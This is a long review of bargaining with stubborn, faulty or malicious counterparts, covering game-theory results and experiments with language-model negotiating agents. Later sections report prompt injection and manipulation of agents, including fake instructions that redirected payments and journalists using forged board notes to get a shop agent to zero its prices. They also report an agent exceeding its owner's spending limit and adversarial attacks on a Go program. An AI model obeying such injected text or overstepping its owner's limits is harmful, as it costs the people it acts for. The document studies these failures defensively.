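
Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) tested it in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* with 392 subjects, who took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10 percent after each round. In some groups, subjects had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70 percent, and everyone knew this. In some groups, either party could also end the talks, leaving each with a third of the remaining sum.

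When subjects faced robots and couldn't leave, 45 percent of their opening demands matched the robots' demand. The option to leave cut this to 13 percent, and the average delay between human players fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. Without robots, only about a tenth of opening demands exceeded two thirds, whether or not subjects could leave. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that between 10 and 13 percent of their subjects were stubborn by nature, so there were stubborn people for the others to imitate. They suggest that the others didn't do so because subjects had no shared idea of what a stubborn player would demand, although the experiment didn't measure beliefs directly.

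The researchers then allowed only demands of 50 or 70 percent, which left one way to be stubborn. Without robots, the share of 70 percent demands rose by 15 percentage points but stayed well below its level with robots. This suggests that pretending to be stubborn will work best where a particular kind of rigid counterpart is already familiar, such as a widely used sales program with a known fixed margin.

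The option to leave saved time but didn't significantly increase subjects' total earnings, because they used it too often. In the groups with robots, 18 percent of negotiations between humans ended with the first responder walking out. Some of these responders turned down offers worth more than the third they got by leaving, probably because they thought the offers were unfair. An agent that makes a rigid, greedy demand of a person can therefore lose a deal that would have benefited both.

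In theory, bargaining also ends quickly when the other side's alternatives are private. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) models a seller bargaining with a buyer who may have a better option elsewhere, where either may be committed to a fixed price. If commitment is very rare but could take many forms, a rational buyer accepts at once or leaves.

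### When an agent can prove that it won't move

A software agent might be able to prove that it won't change its position, which a human negotiator can rarely do. It could show its instructions, as long as the counterpart can verify that the agent is running them and that its owner can't change them during the talks. In Wolitzky's model, such evidence raises s. Under his formula, the agent is guaranteed 59 percent of the deal when s is one half, 90 percent when it is 0.9, and all of it when the proof is complete, because the agent is then making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

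In practice, the counterpart's alternatives limit how much the agent can demand, and so does a human counterpart's sense of fairness. Both sides may also prove that they are committed to incompatible demands. If two agents are each locked into demanding 0.6 of the total, they will never agree and both will get nothing.

An agent can also weaken its position by showing the counterpart its instructions. If those instructions are to ask for 0.6 but settle for 0.4 if necessary, the counterpart can safely hold out because it knows the agent isn't stubborn.

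A provable refusal to accept less than half is more useful. Suppose a fraction s of counterparts are locked into demanding 0.6 of the total. The rest are rational and demand 0.6 if the agent will accept it, but otherwise agree to an equal split. An agent that always accepts 0.4 gets 0.4 from everyone. One that provably never takes less than half gets 0.5 from the rational counterparts and nothing from the locked ones, so it gets more on average only if s is below 20 percent.

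The agent can do better by refusing at random. Suppose it can prove that it accepts a demand of 0.6 four times in five and otherwise leaves for good. A rational counterpart would expect 0.48 from that demand, which is less than the 0.5 it gets from an equal split, so it has no reason to pretend that it can't give way. The agent still gets 0.32 on average from counterparts that really can't give way.

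| Agent's rule for a demand of 0.6 | 10% locked | 30% locked | 70% locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Never accept | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Accept four times in five | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The random rule earns the agent more than always accepting does, as long as fewer than about 56 percent of counterparts are locked. The agent therefore needs only a rough estimate of that share. But the rule works only if counterparts can read and verify it before they choose their demands, and if the agent actually walks away one time in five from an offer that is better than nothing.

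## What if some members of a group are faulty?

An agent dealing with one counterpart can limit its losses by settling for less or walking away. In a group, one faulty member can ruin the result for everyone, and the others may not know which member it is. How well an agent can protect itself then depends more on the group's rules and size than on the agent's own strategy.

A faulty participant is a member that may do anything, whether through failure or malice. Computer scientists call such members Byzantine, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

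### Resilience and immunity

Halpern describes separate protections against coalitions and against faults. Let σ be a set of strategies, one per member.

- σ is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k members can gain by deviating together.
- σ is t-immune if no group of up to t members can make anyone else worse off by deviating.

In symbols, immunity requires that

$$u_i(\tau_T,\sigma_{-T}) \ge u_i(\sigma)$$

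for every group T of at most t members, everything τ that they might do, and every member i outside T. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium has both properties, and the coalition must not gain even if the faulty members help it. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust, which means that it offers no protection against faults.

Halpern's example is a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each member gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 each and those who stay get 0. No coalition can gain by leaving, because 2 is the most anyone can get. But if a single member leaves by mistake, everyone still at the table drops from 2 to 0. Staying is therefore k-resilient for every k, but it isn't 1-immune.

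Suppose there are ten members and each of the other nine fails, and so leaves, with probability q. An agent that stays gets 2 only if all nine stay, while leaving gets it 1 for certain. Staying is worth it only if

$$2(1-q)^9 \ge 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \le 1-2^{-1/9} \approx 0.074.$$

Ganzfried's safe equilibrium gives the same limit of 7.4 percent, because a saboteur would always leave. The limit is 29 percent with three members and 0.7 percent with a hundred. These figures assume that members fail independently. If one shared fault made all the others leave, the limit would be 50 percent for a group of any size.

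Everyone leaving is also an equilibrium, and a much more robust one. A member who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do, and no coalition smaller than the whole group can gain by staying. If all ten members leave, they are therefore protected against almost any combination of coalitions and faults, but they earn only half of what they could have.

They would do better to change the rules so that the deal could go ahead with any seven of the ten. Having everyone stay would then be 3-immune, and an agent should stay as long as each of the others failed less than about 39 percent of the time.

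### Playing well around faulty members

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) defines an equilibrium in which each non-faulty member's strategy remains a best response whoever the faulty members are and whatever they do, as long as at most t members are faulty. With t = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone else may be faulty, each member needs a strategy that is best against anything the others could do.

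Eliaz's condition doesn't limit how much the faulty members can hurt the rest. Suppose any member can crash a shared server, lowering everyone else's payoff by 1 whatever they do. The others have no reason to change their strategies, so the equilibrium can be fault-tolerant in Eliaz's sense, but it isn't immune because the crash still hurts them. The Rock-Paper-Scissors equilibrium is immune, since nobody can hurt a player who uses it, but it isn't fault-tolerant, since Paper is a better response to an opponent stuck on Rock. Staying at the bargaining table fails both tests, because a member who leaves hurts those who stay, and they should then leave too.

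Eliaz mainly asks how to design rules that still produce the right outcome when some people misunderstand them. He proves that a planner can do this for a broad class of goals if the group has n members, with n at least three, and fewer than n/2 − 1 of them are faulty. A group of ten can therefore include up to three faulty members, and the planner doesn't need to know who they are or how they will behave.

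Many games have no equilibrium that is both rational and immune. *Does Nash Envy Immunity?* (Yu, 2018) gives a small example in which two people each choose between a movie and shopping.

| | Other sees movie | Other goes shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Sees movie | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Goes shopping | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each person does better by seeing the movie whatever the other does, so both see it and get 4. But either could go shopping instead and cut the other's payoff to 1. The only immune choice is for both to go shopping, because each is then already doing the other as much harm as possible and can't make the other worse off by switching. They both get 0, although either could have guaranteed at least 1 by seeing the movie.

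Yu proves that every two-player game has an immune set of strategies, but the example shows why an agent shouldn't aim for immunity alone. Yu also gives an efficient test that designers can use to check whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that is also immune.

### Doing without a trusted mediator

A trusted mediator can create robust equilibria that wouldn't otherwise exist. In the generals' puzzle, one general must send an order to attack or retreat, and all the loyal soldiers must make the same decision. If the general is loyal, they must also follow his order. With a mediator this is easy, because the general tells the mediator, who tells everyone else.

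Without signatures that can't be forged, a general and two soldiers can't reliably agree on an order if one of the three may be a traitor. A soldier who hears "attack" from the general, and hears from the other soldier that the order was "retreat", can't tell which of them is lying. Adding a third soldier solves the problem. Each soldier passes on the order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one soldier lies, each loyal soldier still has the general's real order in two of his three versions. If the general sent conflicting orders, all three soldiers are loyal and see the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. A group of n can tolerate t traitors in this way only if n is at least 3t + 1.

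In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018) work out how large a group must be for its members to replace a mediator by exchanging messages. They assume that up to k members may collude for gain and up to t may do anything. They suggest thinking of the t members as rational players whose goals nobody else knows.

| What the members have | Group must be larger than | Smallest group, k = 1, t = 1 | Smallest group, k = 1, t = 3 |
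|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | 3k + 3t | 7 | 13 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a punishment | 2k + 3t | 6 | 12 |
| Broadcasts | 2k + 2t | 5 | 9 |
| Cryptography | k + 3t | 5 | 11 |
| Cryptography and verified signatures | k + t | 3 | 5 |

Here, a punishment is a way for the other members to make everyone worse off than in the equilibrium, which deters rational members from cheating. The last three rows allow a small chance of error or a small gain from cheating. Verified signatures help most because a soldier can no longer lie about what the general ordered. They require a public-key infrastructure, a system the group trusts to link each signature to its owner. The limits are worst cases, so in a smaller group only some equilibria require the mediator.

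Late messages make the problem harder, because a sound member can't tell whether another member is silent or its message is still on the way. According to *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018), if there is no limit on delays, private messages alone are enough only when n exceeds 4k + 4t. A group with one colluder and one faulty member then needs nine members instead of seven, though seven are enough if the members accept a small error.

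A program that stops does less damage than one that sends false messages, so a group can survive more crashes than lies. But existing methods designed for crashes become fragile if a member would profit from disagreement, for example by spending the same money twice on a blockchain. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) considers a group of n members in which t may crash and k would profit from disagreement. It proves that when message delays have an unknown limit, no method can guarantee agreement if k + 2t is at least n, unless it uses baiting, which rewards a member of a coalition for betraying it. Without baiting, seven members can survive three crashes if the rest are honest, but only two if one of the rest wants to cause a disagreement.

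### Safety in numbers

In bargaining, a larger group was more fragile because any one member could ruin the deal. But in many large games, each member only slightly affects the others. *Large Games* (Gradwohl and Kalai, 2021) gives the example of people deciding whether to go out during a pandemic. Staying home is worth h to each person, and going out is worth 1 − p, where p is the share of the others who go out.

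In one equilibrium, each person goes out with probability 1 − h, which makes the two choices equally good on average. Suppose ten of 1,001 people behave in a completely unexpected way. They can change p by at most 0.01, so nobody else can gain more than 0.01 by responding to them. An agent in such a game can ignore a few faulty participants without finding out who they are.

Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, prove general versions of this result for players who don't mind missing a small gain. If no player can change another's payoff by much, every Nash equilibrium tolerates a number of faulty players proportional to the group's size. If players can change one another's payoffs by a lot, but payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action, at least one equilibrium tolerates a number that grows with the square root of the group's size.

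That equilibrium may not be a good one. The bargaining table meets the condition, and its fault-tolerant equilibrium is the one where everyone leaves.

### The price of malice

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, measure how much harm a small amount of malice does to traffic. Ordinary drivers choose the fastest route, while a malicious player controls a fraction ε of the traffic and tries to slow everyone else down. If D(ε) is the ordinary drivers' average delay in equilibrium, the price of malice is

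$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{D(\varepsilon)-D(0)}{\varepsilon\,D(0)}.$$

A price of 4 means that putting 1 percent of traffic under malicious control increases everyone else's delay by about 4 percent. This happens on a network of five parallel roads, with link roads that let drivers circle back, if delay is proportional to traffic. Each ordinary driver uses one of the five roads, but a malicious driver can use all of them in one trip. If delay grew with the fourth power of traffic, the same 1 percent would increase delay by about 17 percent.

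The price can also be negative. Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, where defecting alone earns 5 points. A third player can give up some of its own points to inspect them, which takes 3 points from anyone who defects. A self-interested inspector doesn't inspect, so both players defect and get 1 point each. A malicious one inspects to hurt them. Defecting alone then earns 2 points, so both players cooperate and get 3 each.

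Babaioff and colleagues call this the "windfall of malice" and find it in a road network too. The malicious traffic slows every road that can become congested, which pushes some ordinary drivers onto a route with a fixed travel time, where they don't delay anyone. If delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, making 1 percent of the traffic malicious reduces the other drivers' delay by about 0.4 percent.

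Designers should not rely on this benefit, because the malicious player in these examples is shortsighted. If it understood the effect of its inspections, it would stop inspecting. *Fear in Mediation* explores whether a mediator could produce the same benefit deliberately. A mediator can in some games, but the paper proves that in a large class of others, including Babaioff and colleagues' road networks, no mediator can improve on the best Nash equilibrium.

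### Teammates that may turn

An agent can sometimes work out which teammate is faulty from that teammate's actions. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained teams of agents by trial and error to earn a shared reward. In each training or test episode, an adversary could take over one member and choose its actions.

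Earlier methods prepared for faulty teammates by finding one strategy that did well on average over all the possibilities, or by treating every teammate as an enemy. Li and colleagues instead gave each agent a neural network that uses what the agent has seen so far to estimate which teammate is faulty. The agent chooses its actions to suit that estimate. The network could learn from the correct answers during training, but during tests the agents had only their own limited observations.

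They tested the method on a simple matrix game, a food-gathering task and a battle in the video game StarCraft II, where four agents fought three enemies. The threats included a teammate trained to do as much damage as possible, one that acted at random, and one with distorted observations. On average across the threats, the method earned 5.8 percent more than the alternatives in the matrix game, 5.9 percent more in food-gathering and 25.5 percent more in StarCraft. Against the most damaging teammate, it did about as well as agents that were told which teammate was the traitor. When no agent was faulty, it did about as well as ordinary training.

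A faulty member can do harm without attacking anyone, as the StarCraft battles show. With one of the older methods, a traitor walked away from the fight and two teammates followed it, leaving the last one to face three enemies alone. With another, the traitor moved forward and two damaged teammates retreated, apparently expecting it to cover them. The new agents weren't fooled by such moves. But they had trained with only one faulty member, which stayed the same throughout an episode, so the results don't show how they would handle two traitors or a teammate that failed only now and then.

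### Language models that can't agree

Groups of language-model agents can fail even when every member is sound. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes hundreds of simulations in which agents exchanged messages in rounds to try to agree on a single number. The agents didn't agree reliably, even though they had no preference about which number they chose. Larger groups did worse, and a few faulty members reduced the success rate further. The groups usually failed by stalling or running out of time, and much less often because a faulty member had steered them to a bad value.

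*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that language-model agents can fail to agree even when the group has well over the 3t + 1 members that the theory requires to tolerate t faulty ones. The theory guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and agents that improvise in conversation may not follow one. The paper therefore examines how far the classical procedures can help language-model agents. The agents included copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and stronger models may well agree more often.

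In one such procedure, each agent discards the t highest and t lowest numbers it has, including its own, and averages the rest. Suppose t is 1, three sound agents propose 10, 12 and 14, and a faulty one sends 1,000 to one of them and −1,000 to another. The agent that received 1,000 discards it and the 10, and moves to 13. The agent that received −1,000 discards it and the 14, and moves to 11. Whatever the faulty agent sends, the sound ones are now at most 2 apart instead of 4, and they can repeat the procedure until the difference no longer matters. A few lines of ordinary code can do this, so a designer could have the language models make the proposals and the code combine them.

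The group also needs a rule for what happens if its members never finish. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues consider a default move, which takes effect for any member that hasn't decided. A faulty member can trigger the default by stalling, so the default should be an outcome the others can accept.

Faulty members can also make promises they don't keep. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) tests this in a Stag Hunt, mostly with four language-model players and up to two faulty ones. The faulty players always announce "stag" and then hunt hare. In a milder version, the faulty player breaks its word only half the time, which makes it harder to identify.

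The experiment ran 20 trials of each condition, which is enough to detect large effects but not to show that a group is reliable. A member that behaved well in all 20 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An agent would need to see 39 successes in a row to be equally confident that a member fails less than 7.4 percent of the time, which is the limit for staying at the ten-member bargaining table.

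## How do today's AI agents cope with unreliable or strange counterparts?

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Agents built on language models normally reply to what the other side has written without first solving a game. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they usually reached sensible deals with agents like themselves, but many did badly when the other side answered first, knew more or was good at persuasion.

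### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, and one or two features, such as parking or live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions and paid for one of the offers it received. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses.

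A purchase had value only if it met every requirement. The customer's payoff was

$$U = V F - P,$$

where P is the price, V is the value of having the need met, and F is 1 if the purchase fits and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set V at twice the average price. An agent that pays the average price therefore gains as much from a purchase that fits as it loses from one that doesn't, so it should accept an unchecked offer only if more than half of such offers fit.

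When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the leading models still did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right menu. But every model strongly favored the first offer it received, taking it in 60 to 100 percent of cases. In the least lopsided result, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

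Accepting the first suitable offer costs an agent nothing if all the offers are equally good. But if suitable offers range evenly from $8 to $12, the first will average $10 and the cheapest of three will average $9. Accepting the first offer also rewards a careless or dishonest business that replies instantly.

The agents made worse purchases when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total payoff fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. A designer could avoid part of this problem by using ordinary code to collect offers until a deadline and compare them.

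These counterparts were mostly honest businesses that answered questions. Neither side learned from earlier deals, so the experiment doesn't show whether customers' agents would eventually avoid a business that had let them down.

### Sellers who know more than buyers

A patient buyer can still be cheated if it can't judge what it is buying. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets for expert services, such as medical or legal advice. Four sellers competed for four buyers, and GPT-5.1 played all eight.

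Each buyer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved either kind. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. A buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

In one version, buyers could verify which treatment they had received, so sellers couldn't charge for the expensive one and provide the cheap one, but they could still provide the wrong one. A buyer can predict this from the seller's profit margins, because a self-interested seller prefers the treatment with the larger margin. The table shows average prices in markets that lasted one round.

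| Sellers' instructions | Price of cheap and expensive treatment | Seller's margins | Buyer's expected payoff if sellers follow their incentives | Buyers who entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | 1 | All |
| Maximize own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 3 | None |

The buyers seem to have looked only at how low the prices were. They entered the market where sellers gained by cheating, even though staying out was worth more, and avoided the market where sellers had nothing to gain by cheating.

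A buyer that relied on the margins would also have made mistakes, because the sellers in the second row often intended to cheat despite those margins. A model that assumes purely rational sellers misses this behavior. At prices of 5 and 9, if a seller gives the cheap treatment for a big problem with probability c, the buyer's expected payoff is 3 − 3c, and entering is worthwhile only if c is below about 47 percent. If some sellers are saboteurs that always provide the wrong treatment and the rest are honest, entering is worthwhile only if saboteurs make up less than 28 percent of sellers.

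Erlei and Meub also ran markets for 16 rounds, without verification. When sellers were told to maximize their own payoffs, almost all buyers took part from the fourth round on, even though the sellers nearly always planned to use the cheap treatment. The four buyers earned $55 in total when they could tell sellers apart and $160 when they couldn't, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying out. When sellers had no stated goal, buyers did better if they could tell sellers apart, earning $184 rather than $103.

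Changing the rules worked better than relying on the buyers' judgment. In one-round markets where sellers had to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer entered. Instructing sellers to care about fairness or about the total payoff also removed most of the cheating, but a buyer can't choose its counterpart's instructions. These results come from one model playing both roles, with 50 one-round markets or 15 longer ones in each condition.

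### When the other side has a better model

A sound counterpart can also cost an agent money by bargaining better than it does. *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees a budget of $100 each. Claude asked them what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

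Three other markets ran in parallel. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest at the time. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Those are large differences when the median price was $12. One buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 for the same bicycle when Haiku was.

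The employees didn't notice. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. An owner's satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an agent is losing to its counterparts.

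Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference either, once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. The counterparts were colleagues' agents in a friendly market, so the experiment is little evidence of how Opus or Haiku would deal with one that cheated.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel, in which employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. The researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. The main weakness was that agents didn't know enough about their owners' tastes. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent that asks for the wrong book will look irrational to its counterpart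 even if it bargains perfectly.

Other researchers have found smaller gaps. In the retail negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than they would have in an even match. A Yale analysis uses 15,000 simulated negotiations to study which of five leading models comes out ahead and why. The announcement, reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), named neither the models nor the winner.

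### Accepting a deal worse than no deal

Agreeing to a loss is more serious than getting a slightly bad price. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, counted loss-making agreements in 9,840 negotiations between a manufacturer and a retailer. Each unit cost the manufacturer 30 to make, and the retailer could resell it for 60. Only the retailer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The two had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and if they failed, both got nothing.

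Liang and Xu compared the agents with an equilibrium in which each side updates its beliefs correctly from the other's offers and responds optimally. The table covers the 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. The last column shows how often one side accepted an expected loss.

| Models | Reached agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | Loss-making agreements |
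|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Three middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Three weakest | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 0% |

The failures came mostly from two older models that don't reason before answering. Of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, 36 percent ended in a loss-making agreement, as did 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other model in the weakest group, does reason and had a rate of 3 percent.

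In nearly four fifths of these errors, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue. This is easy to do when the unit price looks fair. Suppose a buyer expecting to sell about 40 units agrees to take 60 at 45 each. The price is halfway between 30 and 60, but the buyer pays 2,700 and expects to earn only about 2,400. The agents made these errors despite instructions in their prompts to reject such offers. A few lines of code that calculate the expected profit would catch the error, whatever the counterpart had said.

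The strongest models had no losses in 720 negotiations, which is consistent with a true loss rate of up to 0.4 percent. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different companies, 3 of 1,440 negotiations produced a loss-making agreement, each time with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

These mixed pairings also show why testing an agent against itself can mislead. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 54 percent of the gains. Against other companies' models, Gemini got 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller, the best results of the three models, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller. A designer who had seen only Gemini's matches against itself would have thought it was an ordinary bargainer.

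All nine models divided the gains more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, buyers got 40 percent of the gains instead of the predicted 13 percent or so. When delay hurt the seller much more, buyers got 71 percent instead of 91. An agent that held out for its equilibrium share would therefore misjudge these counterparts. But the agents had been told how much delay hurt each side, which two strangers usually wouldn't know.

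An agent can also exceed its owner's limits without making an obvious arithmetic error. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 to $900 and accepted it, perhaps treating the discount as success.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other agent receives it. They ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models. In free conversation, the models reached agreement in about 97 and 93 percent of trials, and both reached 100 percent when they had to use a fixed format for offers. The format eliminated only one or two failures per model, too few to show how much it helped. Adding the checks made the results less variable.

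They also ran auctions in which bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the other bidders do. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so only once, though it was usually close. A bidder in such an auction doesn't need to predict the other bidders, so misjudging them can't explain its errors.

### Understanding a counterpart without using the knowledge

Many of the methods in earlier sections start with a model of the counterpart. But a language model may describe its counterpart accurately and still bargain without using that description.

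In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, color, warranty and delivery date, and each side cared about them to different degrees. In some trials, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked summary of the other's priorities. They ran 100 trials per condition with Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

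The informed agents understood what they were told. By the middle of a negotiation, they identified the other side's priorities in their written reasoning with over 70 percent accuracy. But the information often helped the other side instead. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss could be. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 22 percent.

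The sellers used the information to please the buyer. A good negotiator who learns that a buyer badly wants the luxury interior will offer it in exchange for a higher price, but these sellers tended to concede such points without getting anything back. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much each side cared about price. A faulty counterpart that opened with an absurd figure could therefore shift the final price a lot, although the researchers didn't test this.

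Having the agents write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer didn't make their agreements more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent, but the rise may be noise, since the same uninformed set-up failed 13 percent of the time in one experiment and 5 percent in the other.

Zhang and Sarkar's models had the opposite problem. They misjudged their opponents but responded correctly to their own estimates. Those games required a single calculated choice, while a car negotiation requires an agent to coordinate concessions over many turns, so a designer can't assume an agent good at one will be good at the other.

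Accommodating agents do well enough when their counterparts are accommodating too. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. Language models made cautious, generous proposals that other language models usually accepted, and their total gains were similar to those of people trading with people. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals and earned the most, even though many of their proposals were rejected.

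### Talking an agent into a bad deal

A hostile counterpart can tell an agent something false. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses send customers' agents invented awards, fake reviews, frightening claims about competitors, or text disguised as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, though the most forceful fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business, and these models also fell for some of the other tricks.

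The businesses wrote these messages in advance and couldn't adapt them. People can keep trying until something works, as the staff of *The Wall Street Journal* did in late 2025, after Anthropic put a Claude-based agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in their newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists chatted with Claudius and twice got it to cut all its prices to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of the AI supervising it. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

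This was a public stunt without a control group, and the customers enjoyed breaking the shop. But it shows a risk that average results hide. If each of 70 customers has only a 1 percent chance of talking an agent into giving everything away, the chance that at least one succeeds is about even. If the agent then changes the price for everyone, that one success costs the shop as much as 70 would. An agent that could change prices only within limits fixed in code would lose far less.

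Adversaries also disrupted earlier models, sometimes through emotional pressure alone. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 closed significantly fewer deals when greedy or adversarial agents took part, and another in which pretending to be desperate raised an agent's payoff by 20 percent. The paper's own system uses ordinary code to set every number and the language model only for wording, so emotional appeals can't change the price.

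Hostility isn't necessarily the best way to win, however. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then carried out more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to do better, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants also used disguised instructions. An agent in an open market should therefore expect both warmth and such instructions, possibly from the same counterpart.

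### Superhuman play with a blind spot

*PieArena* (2026) reports that leading agents can negotiate as well as business-school students but still have problems with robustness and trustworthiness. In the board game Go, too, agents can be very skilled but far from robust.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat it. The attacker practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo, which let it search for positions that KataGo misjudged. The published version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

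The attacker wasn't good at Go. Its main trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones. The same trick beat other top programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training programs on hand-made examples of the trick, training them against a series of new attackers, and replacing the usual kind of neural network with a different one. Some of the defended programs stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat it. Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring.

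KataGo plays excellently in normal games, but its strategy is highly exploitable, which an equilibrium strategy would not be. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in small poker games, but Go is too large for that, so they can only train attackers and see how much they win. Even if one attacker fails, a better one might succeed.

These results are more relevant to hostile counterparts than to broken ones. The attackers needed a lot of practice to find the flaw, though anyone can use the trick once somebody publishes it. A program that makes random mistakes is unlikely to stumble on a sequence that exploits the flaw.

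### Counterparts that break at a known rate

In markets and two-sided negotiations, researchers have measured how language-model agents perform against ordinary, better-informed, stronger and persuasive counterparts. They have hardly tested them when a known fraction of counterparts is broken. The nearest experiments are the repeated games described earlier, where researchers flipped 10 percent of actions, and the group games with faulty members. Those games allow only a few actions, whereas a broken negotiator can send almost anything.

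*Magentic Marketplace* produced one such negotiator by accident. As a buyer, the small model Qwen3-14B sometimes stopped before paying, bought things without any criteria, or criticized its own actions while carrying them out. Bansal and colleagues reported how badly this served its customers. A business would also want to know how such a buyer harmed the sellers, for example by tying up stock it never paid for.

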